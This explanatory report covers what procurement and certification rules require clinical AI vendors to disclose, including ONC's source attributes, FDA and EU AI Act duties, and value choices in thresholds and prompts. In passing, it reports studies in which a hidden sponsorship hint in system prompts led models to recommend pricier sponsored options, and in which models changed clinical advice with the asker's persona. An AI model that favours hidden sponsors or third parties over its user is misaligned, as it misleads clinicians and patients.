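# What procurement and certification rules require clinical AI vendors to disclose

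## Who must tell whom what about a clinical AI product

A clinical AI product is software that uses a statistical model, trained on past data, in patient care. Some of these products calculate a number, such as the chance that a patient will soon develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Others use a large language model to read the patient's record and write a summary, a letter or a suggested treatment. Many hospitals buy this software from outside companies, whose staff make choices that affect care before a clinician sees any output. They pick the level of risk at which an alert fires, and they may instruct a language model on what to recommend when two treatments look about equally good. These choices trade one person's interest, or one kind of harm, against another, and a hospital can question them only if it knows about them.

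Neither the United States nor the European Union has a single law on what a seller of clinical AI must tell customers such as hospitals. The duties come from various rules that officials wrote mostly for other purposes, such as keeping unsafe medical devices off the market or spending public money properly. Several of these rules changed during 2026.

### The parties

The model developer is the company or research group that trains the model. The vendor is the company that sells or supplies the finished product, whether or not it built the model inside. For a risk score, one company often does both jobs. With language models, the vendor usually pays for access to a model that a large AI company trained, adds its own instructions and filters, and sells the result under its own name. If a hospital asks how the model came to behave as it does, the vendor may not know.

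A health-record company often operates between the vendor and the clinician, selling the system where staff read notes and place orders. It may offer its own AI tools or display those of other vendors. The hospital is the buyer, and "the hospital" here includes purchasing staff, lawyers, a safety team and perhaps a committee that approves AI tools. Clinicians use the product without having chosen it. Patients are affected by its use but normally have no contract with the vendor, so they depend on the hospital for information about it.

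In the United States, three parts of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) matter most. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the certification of health-record software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) pays for much of the country's care and can attach conditions to its payments.

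### Three kinds of rule

ONC has run the US software certification programme since 2010 and describes it as voluntary. A vendor takes its product to an authorised laboratory for testing and then to an authorised certification body, which issues the certificate and keeps checking the product afterwards. Vendors that sell to hospitals have less choice, because CMS requires hospitals in its Promoting Interoperability programme to use certified software. Certified products support care at more than 96% of US hospitals, according to MLO's *HHS finalizes rule to advance health IT interoperability and algorithm transparency*.

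A vendor that breaks the certification rules must normally submit a plan to correct the fault. ASTP/ONC's *Certification Program Enforcement and Oversight* (2025) lists harsher steps: suspension, during which the vendor may not sell the product as certified, termination, and a ban on certifying anything else the vendor makes. Under eCFR's *§ 170.581 Certification ban*, withdrawing a product from the programme during an investigation can also trigger the ban. Termination also hurts the hospital using the product, because its software no longer meets the requirements of Medicare's incentive programmes. That is a reason to expect officials to use termination sparingly.

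Medical device authorisation rules apply when a vendor intends its product for a medical purpose. *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* (Sarata, 2023) explains that US law defines a device to include an article "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in treating or preventing disease. Congress has excluded some decision support software from that definition, so one product can be a device while another that looks like it on screen is not. The requirements depend on the device's risk. According to FDA's *Overview of Device Regulation*, most moderate-risk devices need a 510(k), in which the company must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. High-risk devices need premarket approval, a more involved process that includes clinical data. Companies must also follow labelling rules and report incidents in which a device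 may have contributed to a death or serious injury. A company that breaks these rules faces warning letters, seizure of its products, court injunctions or, with the Department of Justice involved, criminal prosecution.

A buyer's conditions apply to vendors that want to sell to it. A vendor that will not meet them loses the sale or, after signing, faces whatever remedies the contract provides. The buyer may be a government agency following a written policy or a single hospital whose lawyers draft their own terms. Contracts can require more detail than any regulation, such as a specific threshold or a line in a model's instructions. The terms also depend on bargaining power, so a large hospital group can insist on answers that a small rural hospital, offered a standard contract, may never get.

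Some rules about clinical AI, such as the federal nondiscrimination rule for patient care decision support tools, bind hospitals but not vendors. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, also has a new voluntary AI certification. *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026) describes it as designed for everyone from major health systems to small rural clinics. It certifies those organisations, not the products they buy. Such rules affect vendors indirectly, when hospitals that must account for their own conduct start asking vendors questions.

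### Four audiences

A disclosure can go to a regulator, a buyer, a clinician or the public, and these readers need different things. Regulators decide whether a company may sell the product, and they can demand long files and assign specialists to read them. Buyers compare products and try to judge how each would work with their own patients and staffing. A clinician with a patient waiting may have only a few seconds to read a disclosure. Patients, journalists and researchers often want to know whether the vendor, regulators, buyers and clinicians did their jobs.

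Suppose a vendor knows that its sepsis model misses more cases among patients on dialysis. It may report this to the FDA in an application, but the information can stop there without anyone lying. The hospital's purchasing team will learn of it only if a rule requires the vendor to include it in the material that comes with the product, or if someone on the team asks. Clinicians will see it only if the hospital or the health-record company shows it to them, and the public may find only a short summary of the FDA's decision.

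Officials and critics have disagreed about who disclosures are for. ONC's source attributes were details about a decision support tool that certified software had to make available to its users. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged clinicians to tell their leadership and software developers to "show me the source attributes!" When ONC decided in October 2026 to repeal the requirement, one of its reasons was that clinicians rarely opened the information during care. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) accepts that point but argues that the main readers were always the hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams, who could use the attributes before a tool went live and later compare the vendor's promises with the tool's performance.

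The two claims are compatible, because a purchasing team might read a document closely once, before signing, and never open it again. A count of bedside views would then barely reflect the use that mattered most. But the essay relies on public consultation comments and has no figures on how often purchasing teams read the attributes.

### Documenting, disclosing and publishing

Documenting a fact means recording it in a file, disclosing it means giving it to a particular recipient, perhaps in confidence, and publishing it means putting it where anyone can read it. A rule can require documentation without disclosure, or disclosure without publication, and US certification contains examples of each kind of requirement. Vendors of certified software must keep the records that show their compliance for ten years, but ONC does not list giving those records to hospitals among their duties. Vendors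 must publish their annual plans and results for real-world testing, and ONC keeps a public list of certified products that it updates at least weekly. A hospital can use the list to check a product's certification status in minutes, but not to find out why the product's alerts fire.

In WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states, AI vendors help decide whether Medicare will approve a treatment in advance, and CMS had information about their performance that became public only through a lawsuit. Nonalgorithmic describes the records, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained in that lawsuit and released in October 2026. In the first three months, CMS sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors over problems including late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials, and did not say so publicly. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose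 to 84% after clinical staff reviewed the rest. Reviewers therefore approved 22 of the 38 requests in every hundred that the software had not. The model was not necessarily wrong in those cases, since a cautious design would pass every doubtful request to a person. But the vendors' pay depends partly on savings from denials, so doctors and patients would want to see that number. CMS already had it and, as the vendors' customer, could act on it.

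A model card is a short structured document that describes a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, uses the term for the source attributes and compares them to nutrition labels. AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria* treats these attributes as a minimum that others could build on to make more advanced cards. A vendor can keep a model card in its own files, send it to customers or post it online, so the existence of a card is little evidence of who has read it. A card that describes only the model can also be completely accurate and still omit what the vendor did to the model's output afterwards.

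Vendors often cite trade secrecy as their reason for not making information public. The law generally protects information that has commercial value because competitors do not know it, provided that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Training data, a model's internal parameters and the instructions a vendor writes for a language model can all qualify. The law protects against theft and breach of confidence, but does not stop a rival from reaching the same result independently. Trade secrecy does not generally excuse a vendor from giving a regulator what the law requires, but it does limit what the regulator may pass on. For example, US freedom of information law has an exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. A hospital that signs a confidentiality agreement can likewise hold information that it may not share with its patients.

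ONC bars vendors of certified software from forbidding customers to discuss certain aspects of the software's performance and the vendors' business practices, although it allows some restrictions that protect legitimate business interests. Much of what a buyer would want to know about a value-laden choice is also not very secret. If a vendor discloses its alert threshold and its reasons for choosing it, a competitor without the model gains little. The instructions for a language model are a harder case because a competitor could copy them word for word.

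### Two invented products

The sepsis alert is an invented product. Every hour, its model estimates a patient's chance of sepsis from vital signs and laboratory results. The vendor has set the alert threshold, the score at or above which the software alerts a nurse, at 6%. For one group of patients, whose risk the model tends to underestimate, the vendor has lowered the threshold to 4%. It has also capped alerts at twenty per ward per day, because staff who receive too many begin to ignore them. Once a ward reaches the cap, the software sends no more alerts until midnight, so a patient who scores 9% late in the evening may not trigger an alert, even though a patient who scored 6% that morning did. The group adjustment and the cap are post-processing, meaning changes to a model's output before the user sees it. None of the three settings changes the underlying score, so a vendor could accurately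 report how well the score separates sicker patients from healthier ones, and that figure would be the same whatever the threshold or cap.

The treatment assistant is also invented. When a clinician opens a patient's record and asks what to prescribe, the assistant proposes a treatment and gives reasons. Its vendor licensed a general-purpose language model and adapted it to favour lower-cost care when the evidence is close. The vendor did this through post-training, further training that rewarded answers its raters preferred, and through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the clinician does not see. This preference has no number comparable to the sepsis alert's 6%, but somebody had to decide what counts as "close", and whether the cost in question is the patient's, the hospital's or the insurer's. An answer that recommends the cheaper drug can read the same whether the preference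 came from the trials or from the vendor.

Both vendors' choices can be defended. Fewer alerts may mean that nurses respond to the ones they get, and a cheaper drug that works as well helps a patient who pays for it. For each rule, we need to know what a hospital considering these two products would learn about the choices built into them.

### Which rules apply in December 2026

Disclosure requirements for clinical AI products depend on the date. ONC published HTI-5, the rule that repeals the source attributes, on October 28, 2026. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives its effective date as December 28, with a few amendments taking effect on January 1, 2027. The current version of the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) dates from January 29 and replaced a version issued just over three weeks earlier.

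In Europe, lawmakers postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems before most of them began to apply. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) presents the changes as helping companies while keeping the law's main provisions, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval in June. 송 (2026), in *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*, gives the new dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those inside regulated products. A hospital buying software this winter will therefore do so before the postponed duties apply. Wery (2026), in *IA : que prévoit l'accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?*, lists the removal of double regulation as another part of the deal. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls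 the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks Brussels has mainly gained time.

| Rule | Who must comply | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US certification: AI source attributes | Vendors of certified health-record software | In force until the repeal takes effect on December 28 |
| FDA guidance on decision support that is not a device | No one directly; it explains where the FDA draws the line | Current version dates from January 29, 2026 |
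| FDA device rules | Device manufacturers | In force, with new quality-system rules since February 2, 2026 |
| US nondiscrimination rule | Hospitals and other providers that receive federal funds | In force |
| EU medical device law | Device manufacturers | In force |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Providers of AI systems, and to a lesser degree the hospitals that use them | Main duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
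| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Developers of those models | Duties began in August 2025 |
| US federal purchasing policy | Agencies and, through contracts, their vendors | White House budget office memoranda from 2025 set the terms |
| NHS purchasing in England | Suppliers to the NHS | Buyers use a standard assessment and clinical safety standards |
| US hospitals' own contracts | Whoever signs them | Terms differ from hospital to hospital |

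## Value judgments built into clinical AI

Data alone cannot settle a choice that depends on values. They can show how many septic patients a ward will miss at a given setting, but not how many needless alarms are worth tolerating to avoid one of those misses. Decision analysts, who brought their methods into medicine in the 1950s, distinguish probability, the chance that something happens, from utility, a number for how much somebody wants it or minds it. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) argues that recent work on medical AI has mostly neglected utilities. Utilities still enter medical AI through choices that look purely technical.

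The first example is an equation much simpler than any AI model. Doctors use the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) to judge how well a patient's kidneys work, and eGFR cut-offs help decide who can have a transplant. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the result according to whether the patient was Black, because this brought the estimate closer to directly measured kidney function. Major hospitals began to challenge the adjustment in 2020, partly because it could delay Black patients' access to transplants, and a national task force then recommended a new equation without race. The dispute was partly about data and partly about whether the equation should be judged on accuracy alone.

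### What the model predicts

A predictive tool needs a target, the outcome in past records that the model learns to predict. Often the records do not contain what clinicians care about, so the developer picks something close to it. The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help from nurses and primary care teams. It predicted each patient's medical costs, on the assumption that expensive patients were the ones who needed help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, obtained the algorithm's scores, inputs and target at a large academic hospital and compared them with the health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

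The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But at the score where the programme automatically selected patients, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients generated about $1,800 less in yearly costs than White patients with the same number of illnesses, for reasons that probably include poorer access to care and lower trust in it. A model that predicted cost accurately would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were. The developer had left race out of the inputs, but this did not prevent the problem.

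Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models in the same way, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The patients ranked highest by the illness model accounted for less of total spending, 12.1% compared with 16.5% for the cost model. Doctors who reviewed the original algorithm's suggestions corrected very little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled people at random within each band of risk.

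The sepsis alert's vendor faces a similar choice, because hospital records have no field for who truly had sepsis. The vendor could identify cases from billing codes, doctors' written diagnoses, or a rule based on laboratory results and vital signs. A model trained on billing codes would learn to find patients like those hospitals had recognised and billed for, and might do badly with patients like those they had overlooked.

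The developer also decides how heavily to count each kind of error during training. Sepsis is uncommon, so a model can be right most of the time by rating nearly everyone as low risk. One remedy is to count each septic patient more than once, for example as ten patients. This multiplies the predicted odds for every patient by about ten, so a patient whose true risk is 1% gets a score of about 9%. Unless the vendor corrects the scores afterwards, a threshold of 6% will trigger alerts for patients whose true risk is as low as about 0.6%.

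### The alert threshold

Suppose a patient's chance of sepsis is p. Let M stand for the harm of missing a septic patient. Let F stand for the harm of a false alarm, which includes a nurse's time, perhaps a needless course of antibiotics, and some of the staff's willingness to believe the next alert. If the software sends nothing, the expected harm is p × M, because a miss can happen only when the patient has sepsis. If it sends an alert, the expected harm is (1 − p) × F. Alerting is the better option when

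p × M > (1 − p) × F

Solving for p gives the threshold t at which the two sides are equal:

t = F / (F + M)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms. Rearranging the formula gives M / F = (1 − t) / t, so if the scores are accurate probabilities, anyone who knows the threshold can calculate how many false alarms it implies are as bad as one miss. For the sepsis alert's 6% threshold, the answer is 94 / 6, or nearly 16. The threshold implies this ratio even if the vendor never considered it and, for example, picked 6% because nurses on a pilot ward complained about the number of alerts at 5%.

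Suppose the vendor tried thresholds of 10% and 5% on the records of 1,000 patients, 50 of whom had sepsis, before settling on 6%. The numbers below are invented. The last two rows show the total harm, counting each false alarm as 1.

| | Threshold 10% | Threshold 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Septic patients caught | 35 | 45 |
| Septic patients missed | 15 | 5 |
| False alarms | 100 | 250 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 26% | 15% |
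| Implied ratio of harms, miss to false alarm | 9:1 | 19:1 |
| Total harm if a miss counts as 9 | 235 | 295 |
| Total harm if a miss counts as 19 | 385 | 345 |

Lowering the alert threshold from 10% to 5% catches ten more septic patients and produces 150 more false alarms, or 15 for each extra patient caught. A hospital that thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm should stay at 10%, and one that thinks it is nineteen times as bad should move to 5%. The right threshold may differ between a ward with plenty of nurses and one where each false alarm takes the only free nurse away from another patient. Misses harm patients with sepsis, while false alarms burden staff and patients without it.

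Vendors commonly summarise accuracy with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Both columns of the table have the same AUROC, so a buyer who sees only that figure cannot tell whether the product will miss 15 septic patients or 5.

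### Changes after the score

Post-processing can alter these trade-offs again. The sepsis alert's vendor lowered the threshold to 4% for one group because the model tends to underestimate that group's risk. If the scores are taken at face value, this threshold implies that a miss is 24 times as bad as a false alarm, against nearly 16 for everyone else. If patients in the group who score 4% really have a 6% risk, the adjustment restores equal treatment. If their real risk is 4%, the vendor has decided to accept more false alarms in this group than in others, which might also be defensible but would need a different justification. A buyer cannot tell which is true from the thresholds alone, and would also need to know how often patients at each score turned out to have sepsis in each group.

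The cap of twenty alerts per ward per day is harder to fit into the formula. Once a ward reaches the cap, the effective threshold is 100% until midnight, which implies that missing a patient does no harm. The vendor presumably does not believe this. It capped alerts to protect the staff's attention, which the formula cannot capture because it gives the twentieth false alarm of the day the same F as the first. A threshold that rose through the day would also protect attention, but it would still trigger an alert for a patient who scored 40% at eleven at night.

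### An alert that a drug maker paid for

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company that sold health-record software to doctors, took money from a drug maker to let it influence this kind of setting. In January 2020, Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million to end criminal and civil investigations. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the company admitted taking kickbacks from a major opioid manufacturer. It had asked for nearly $1 million to create a pain alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The manufacturer's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it. In its sales pitch, Practice Fusion told the manufacturer to expect a good return from the extra prescriptions.

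The civil settlement also covered thirteen other sponsored alerts, about which the company admitted nothing. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that drug companies helped choose the guidelines behind alerts, set the criteria for when they appeared and in some cases drafted their wording. Doctors wrote many prescriptions after seeing such alerts between 2014 and 2019.

An alert of this kind needs no machine learning, but drug makers could influence a predictive tool at the same points where they influenced these alerts. The department complained that the alerts "did not always reflect accepted medical standards", which suggests that some of them did. A doctor who checked one of those against a guideline would have found nothing wrong, because guidelines often allow several treatments and a sponsor can pay for its own to be suggested more often. To see the problem, the doctor would have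 needed to know who chose the criteria and who paid.

### The layers of a generative product

The treatment assistant has no threshold to inspect. Its preference for lower-cost care can enter at several layers, which different companies control. For example, a clinician might ask it about a patient with type 2 diabetes whose blood sugar is still too high on metformin, the usual first drug, and who has no heart or kidney disease. The options include a sulfonylurea, an old and cheap type of pill, and an SGLT2 inhibitor, which is newer and usually costs more. Both lower blood sugar, but sulfonylureas more often push it dangerously low and tend to cause weight gain. Whether the evidence is "close" depends on how much weight those side effects get.

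The developer of the base model first trains it to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, which may include guidelines, journal articles, drug advertising and patients' complaints. The developer's values influence the model through its choices about which text to include and remove, and the vendor has no say in those choices. If the collection contains far more writing about sulfonylureas than about newer diabetes drugs because sulfonylureas have existed for longer, the model may lean towards them.

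Post-training changes the model's behaviour, often a great deal. Some people write example answers for the model to imitate, and raters rank the model's own answers. This can involve few people. Yu and colleagues note that OpenAI used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, an early model of this type. The treatment assistant is post-trained twice, first by the model's developer and then by the vendor, whose raters reward the cheaper option when they judge the evidence to be close. Raters who look only at blood sugar will reward the sulfonylurea, but those who worry about dangerous lows may not. The resulting preference is spread across billions of parameters, and no one can locate it in the model. The clearest written record of it is the vendor's instructions to its raters, if the vendor kept them.

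The system prompt is much easier to inspect, because it is ordinary text. The vendor's might tell the model to recommend the less expensive drug when two are similarly effective. The vendor can change that sentence in a minute, or use different versions for different customers. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested how a short instruction affects flight recommendations by adding a mild hint about sponsorship to the system prompts of twelve models. On average, the ten open-weight models recommended a sponsored flight, at roughly twice the price, 46.9% of the time. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0%. A clinician might weaken the treatment assistant's preference by asking for a table of options, prices and side effects. This may work less well for treatments, because flights have posted prices that anyone can compare, and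 a preference from post-training could also affect what goes into the table.

When the user asks a question, many products also search a library chosen by the vendor and add the passages they find to the prompt. If the library includes the hospital's list of preferred drugs, "lower cost" will tend to mean lower cost to the hospital. If it includes an insurer's price list, the assistant may favour a drug that is cheap for the insurer but leaves the patient with a larger bill.

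Output filters check or edit the answer before it appears. A filter might block doses above a limit, add a warning or replace brand names with generic ones. Suppose clinicians complain about long replies, so the vendor adds a filter that cuts every answer to a single recommendation. For the diabetes patient, the filter would delete the SGLT2 inhibitor from the answer. The clinician would see a confident recommendation and no sign that the choice was close.

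A product can also change when the developer of its underlying model replaces or adjusts that model. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) tested 41 models through the connections that developers offer to other software companies. Only five had a dated version that the researchers could lock in. They had to request the rest by a general name, and for some of those the developer could change the model without notice. The treatment assistant's advice could therefore change even if its vendor left the prompt and filters untouched.

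### Experiments on language models' clinical advice

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 clinical dilemmas with two medically reasonable options each, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or letting the patient go home. They put every case to 12 models ten times and to 25 US physicians once. In 24 of the cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. A typical model, by contrast, gave the same answer in at least nine of ten runs in 82% of the cases. If a hospital uses one AI product, its patients may therefore all get the same view instead of the range they might get from 25 doctors.

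The researchers also estimated how much weight each model's choices gave to four principles of medical ethics. For four of the models, respect for the patient's own wishes got between 6% and 13% of the weight, compared with 43.7% for the physicians as a group. The other eight models were no further from the group than individual physicians were. The exact weights depend on how the options are labelled. When other physicians relabelled which principles each option served, the top-ranked principle stayed the same for only six of the twelve models, although the order of the models by distance from the physicians changed much less. A hospital could therefore rely more on a finding that a model differs from the physicians on this panel than on a finding about which principle it ranks first.

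A patient's stated wishes may change a model's advice less than its wording suggests. In a small pilot reported in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four models one cancer case and one heart case, with and without a sentence about what the patient wanted. Without the sentence, GPT-5.2 rated its own recommendations at 3.5 on a five-point scale of aggressiveness, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro rated theirs at 2.0. With it, every answer acknowledged the patient's values, but the ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. Because the models rated themselves on just two cases, the pilot is more a trial of the method than evidence about the products. Still, a clinician who reads "given your patient's wish to avoid side effects" may reasonably assume that the wish affected the recommendation when it may not have.

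A prompt can easily change whose interests a model's answer favours. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the case of a 14-year-old boy who was short for his age with no known medical cause, and asked about growth hormone. They told the model to answer as the boy's doctor, then as the insurance company, then as his parents. This was an illustration, not a measured experiment. Isaac Kohane, one of the paper's authors, made the same point to a healthcare training programme in 2025. The AI's clinical judgment in the case he presented changed with the frame of reference, while the patient and the facts stayed the same, according to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions—But For Whom?* (2025).

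A model's advice can depend on who seems to be asking. Flathers and colleagues wrote 19 mental health cases in three voices, as a clinician, a family member and the patient, and collected 35,055 answers from 41 models. For binge-eating disorder, 25 of the models recommended the stimulant lisdexamfetamine every time to the clinician and never to the patient. Wording may explain part of the gap, because the clinician's version always named the diagnosis and the patient's usually did not. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, a comparison of three chatbots on 67 brain aneurysm cases, found a similar pattern. None of the chatbots hedged when the case was in the third person, but Claude declined to commit on 13 cases when an anxious patient was speaking. Developers may want models to be cautious with patients, but if a vendor's staff write like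 doctors when testing a model, the results may not predict what patients will see.

The best evidence that such leanings affect care comes from a large public hospital in China. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly offered some patients a chatbot before their appointments and analysed 11,666 visits. The chatbot attached warnings to most mentions of medicines, including 87.6% of mentions of antibiotics, but recommended diagnostic tests without any caution 94.5% of the time. Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it. Yet across everyone offered it, the share of visits that ended in a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%, and the share with a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points, from about 23%.

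The researchers attribute the pattern to developers' fear of liability, since a bad drug recommendation can lead to a lawsuit while an unnecessary test costs the developer nothing. They note that six other models, given the same patients' messages, recommended medicines without caution in 10% to 56% of mentions, and argue that the caution would not vary so much if it simply reflected medical evidence. That is plausible, but the trial randomised access to one chatbot and not its tuning, so it cannot show which layer produced the caution. All six models also recommended tests much more freely than medicines, which might partly reflect ordinary medical writing. It is also unclear whether patients were worse off, because overprescribing is common in China and the researchers do not say whether the net effect was good or bad.

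### How much of this is ordinary design

Vendors have a fair reply to some of these concerns. Medicine is full of cut-offs that imply a ratio of harms hardly anyone writes down, and doctors rarely announce their own leanings. Obermeyer and colleagues called the choice to predict cost "reasonable", because the programme existed partly to save money and much of the industry also predicted cost. The treatment assistant's preference for cheaper drugs might even correct a fault, since Flathers and colleagues cite an audit in which language models recommended care that cost about three times as much as the care physicians chose. Yu and colleagues consider it desirable that users can tune a model's values, although they ask whose values should win. A hospital could use this ability to fit a product to its own patients.

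Full disclosure would also be hard to read. For the treatment assistant, it would include the system prompt, the raters' instructions, the filter rules and the list of sources. In a long product prompt, one sentence about cost can be easy to miss among hundreds about formatting and tone, so a vendor could hide that sentence by disclosing everything.

A rule that required vendors to disclose only contentious choices would depend on vendors recognising them. Practice Fusion knew what it was selling, but the developer of the cost algorithm may well have seen nothing contentious in a standard industry target. The algorithm's effect on Black patients became clear only when researchers compared its scores with people's health.

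Reporting the effects of the choices would avoid some of this. The sepsis alert's vendor could give the number of patients caught, missed and wrongly flagged in each group, before and after the cap. The treatment assistant's vendor could run a few hundred close cases with and without its cost instruction and report how often the recommendation changed, although this would not show the effects of post-training. The University of Minnesota Consortium's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* reports that a group led by Kohane has proposed labels for the values in clinical AI tools. Such a label would record how a product behaved on a set of test cases. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* gives the example of a model that mostly agrees with the majority choices of insurers and differs from those of patients.

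A product may need more than one label. In Basu's pilot, GPT-5.2 rated its advice at 4.0 for aggressiveness on the heart case and 3.0 on the cancer case. This suggests that labels would have to differ by specialty, though two cases are too few to establish it. A label would also describe only the version tested, so an accurate label published in March could be out of date by June if the treatment assistant's vendor had started renting a different model.

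## The 31 source attributes in US health-record certification

Since January 2025, US certification rules have required label-like disclosures for AI tools, which cover how a company built and tested a model more than which values its outputs favour. ONC set this requirement, 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11), in HTI-1, its health IT rule of January 2024. It replaced an older requirement for decision support, and health-record companies had until December 31, 2024 to give their customers updated software. The requirement also matters outside hospitals, because 78% of office-based physicians use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

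### Which tools count

HTI-1 introduced the term "predictive decision support intervention". *Decision support interventions*, ONC's companion guide for software developers, gives the legal definition as technology that supports decisions using "algorithms or models that derive relationships from training data" and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. This includes a model trained on past patients' records but not a score based on rules agreed on by a committee of experts, even if both estimate the same risk.

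In a longer guide to the requirement, ONC (2024) listed tools that would probably count and tools that probably would not. These are some of them:

| Probably counts | Probably does not count | Why the second tool is different |
|---|---|---|
| A model that learned to predict sepsis from patient records | The SOFA score for organ failure | Experts agreed on its rules |
| An equation for kidney function (eGFR) that researchers fitted to patient data | Body mass index | It is a fixed calculation |
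| Software that learned from past messages who should answer new ones | Software that sorts messages by type | It follows rules that someone wrote |
| A language model that drafts clinical notes | Software that makes scanned documents searchable | It does not support a decision |

ONC does not rule on individual products, so each company decides whether its tool meets the definition. Many companies wanted a narrower definition covering only clinical or high-risk tools. ONC refused, arguing that even a model that predicts missed appointments can indirectly affect the care of millions of people.

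Some companies also asked ONC to leave out language models, arguing that they work too differently from other predictive tools. ONC still included those that support decisions. A model that drafts notes qualifies because it influences what the clinician decides to record.

The 31 source attributes do not apply to models that rely only on unsupervised learning, which look for patterns in data without a correct answer to learn from, for example by sorting patients into groups with similar records. ONC reasoned that without a correct answer nobody could judge how accurate or fair such a model was, so its developer could not supply much of the required information. ONC treated language models differently because the next word in a text serves as the correct answer during most of their training, and it considered that people can therefore readily assess their accuracy and fairness. That may be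 true of predicting words, but a hospital wants to know whether a recommended drug suits the patient, and a model that predicts text very well can still give poor advice. ONC acknowledged that further evaluation for particular uses might help.

### Who supplied the tool

ONC first proposed to cover every predictive tool that certified software "enables or interfaces with". Health-record companies objected that they would have to collect information from firms with which they had no contract. The final rule covers only tools "supplied by" the health-record company as part of its certified product. ONC considers a tool "supplied by" a company that has taken on "stewardship and accountability" for it, whether or not the company built the tool. A subsidiary counts as the same company, so a health-record company cannot avoid the requirement by moving its AI work to a subsidiary.

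A health-record company that includes another company's sepsis alert in the package it offers to hospitals must provide the alert's source attributes. If a hospital instead buys the same alert directly from the vendor and connects it to the same software, nobody has to provide them, even when the alert uses data from the health record and appears on the same screen.

The certified software must still have a place for the missing information, which the hospital or the vendor can fill in. ONC expected competition to push vendors to supply it. It compared hospitals to people buying a used car, who prefer one with a complete history report. This might work where several vendors offer similar products and the hospital asks each of them for the same details. A hospital with only one suitable option has much less power to insist on them.

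A similar gap affects language models. A health-record company that builds another firm's model into its product becomes responsible for the source attributes, but HTI-1 does not require the model's developer to provide the information. ONC assumed that companies working so closely together would share it. However, the health-record company may be a small customer of a very large AI developer, which may see no reason to describe its training data.

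### The nine groups of attributes

The company must describe each attribute in plain language and keep the description up to date. The 31 attributes fall into nine groups. In the table, "local data" means data from the places that use the tool.

| Group | Attributes | What the company describes | How many it may mark as unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | The developer's name and contact details; who funded the technical implementation; the value the tool produces; the type of output, such as a prediction or recommendation | 0 |
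| Purpose | 4 | Intended use; intended patients; intended users; intended role in decisions, such as informing or replacing clinical management | 0 |
| Cautions | 2 | Tasks, situations or populations to avoid; known risks, limitations and unsuitable uses | 0 |
| Development | 4 | Criteria for including and excluding training data; use of demographic, social and health-status data as inputs; how representative the training data are; how relevant they are to the intended setting | 0 |
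| Fairness process | 2 | The approach to making the output fair; ways of managing or reducing bias | 0 |
| External validation | 4 | The outside data or setting; who ran the test; how representative the outside data are; how the test worked | 4 |
| Performance | 5 | Validity and fairness in test data from the same source as the training data; validity and fairness in other data; studies of effects on outcomes such as deaths | 3 |
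| Monitoring | 4 | How the company monitors validity and fairness over time; validity and fairness in local data | 2 |
| Updates | 2 | How and how often the company updates the tool; how often it corrects problems with validity and fairness | 2 |

The last column adds up to 11. A summary chart in ONC's guide marks only nine because it omits the two attributes on updates, which the regulation includes.

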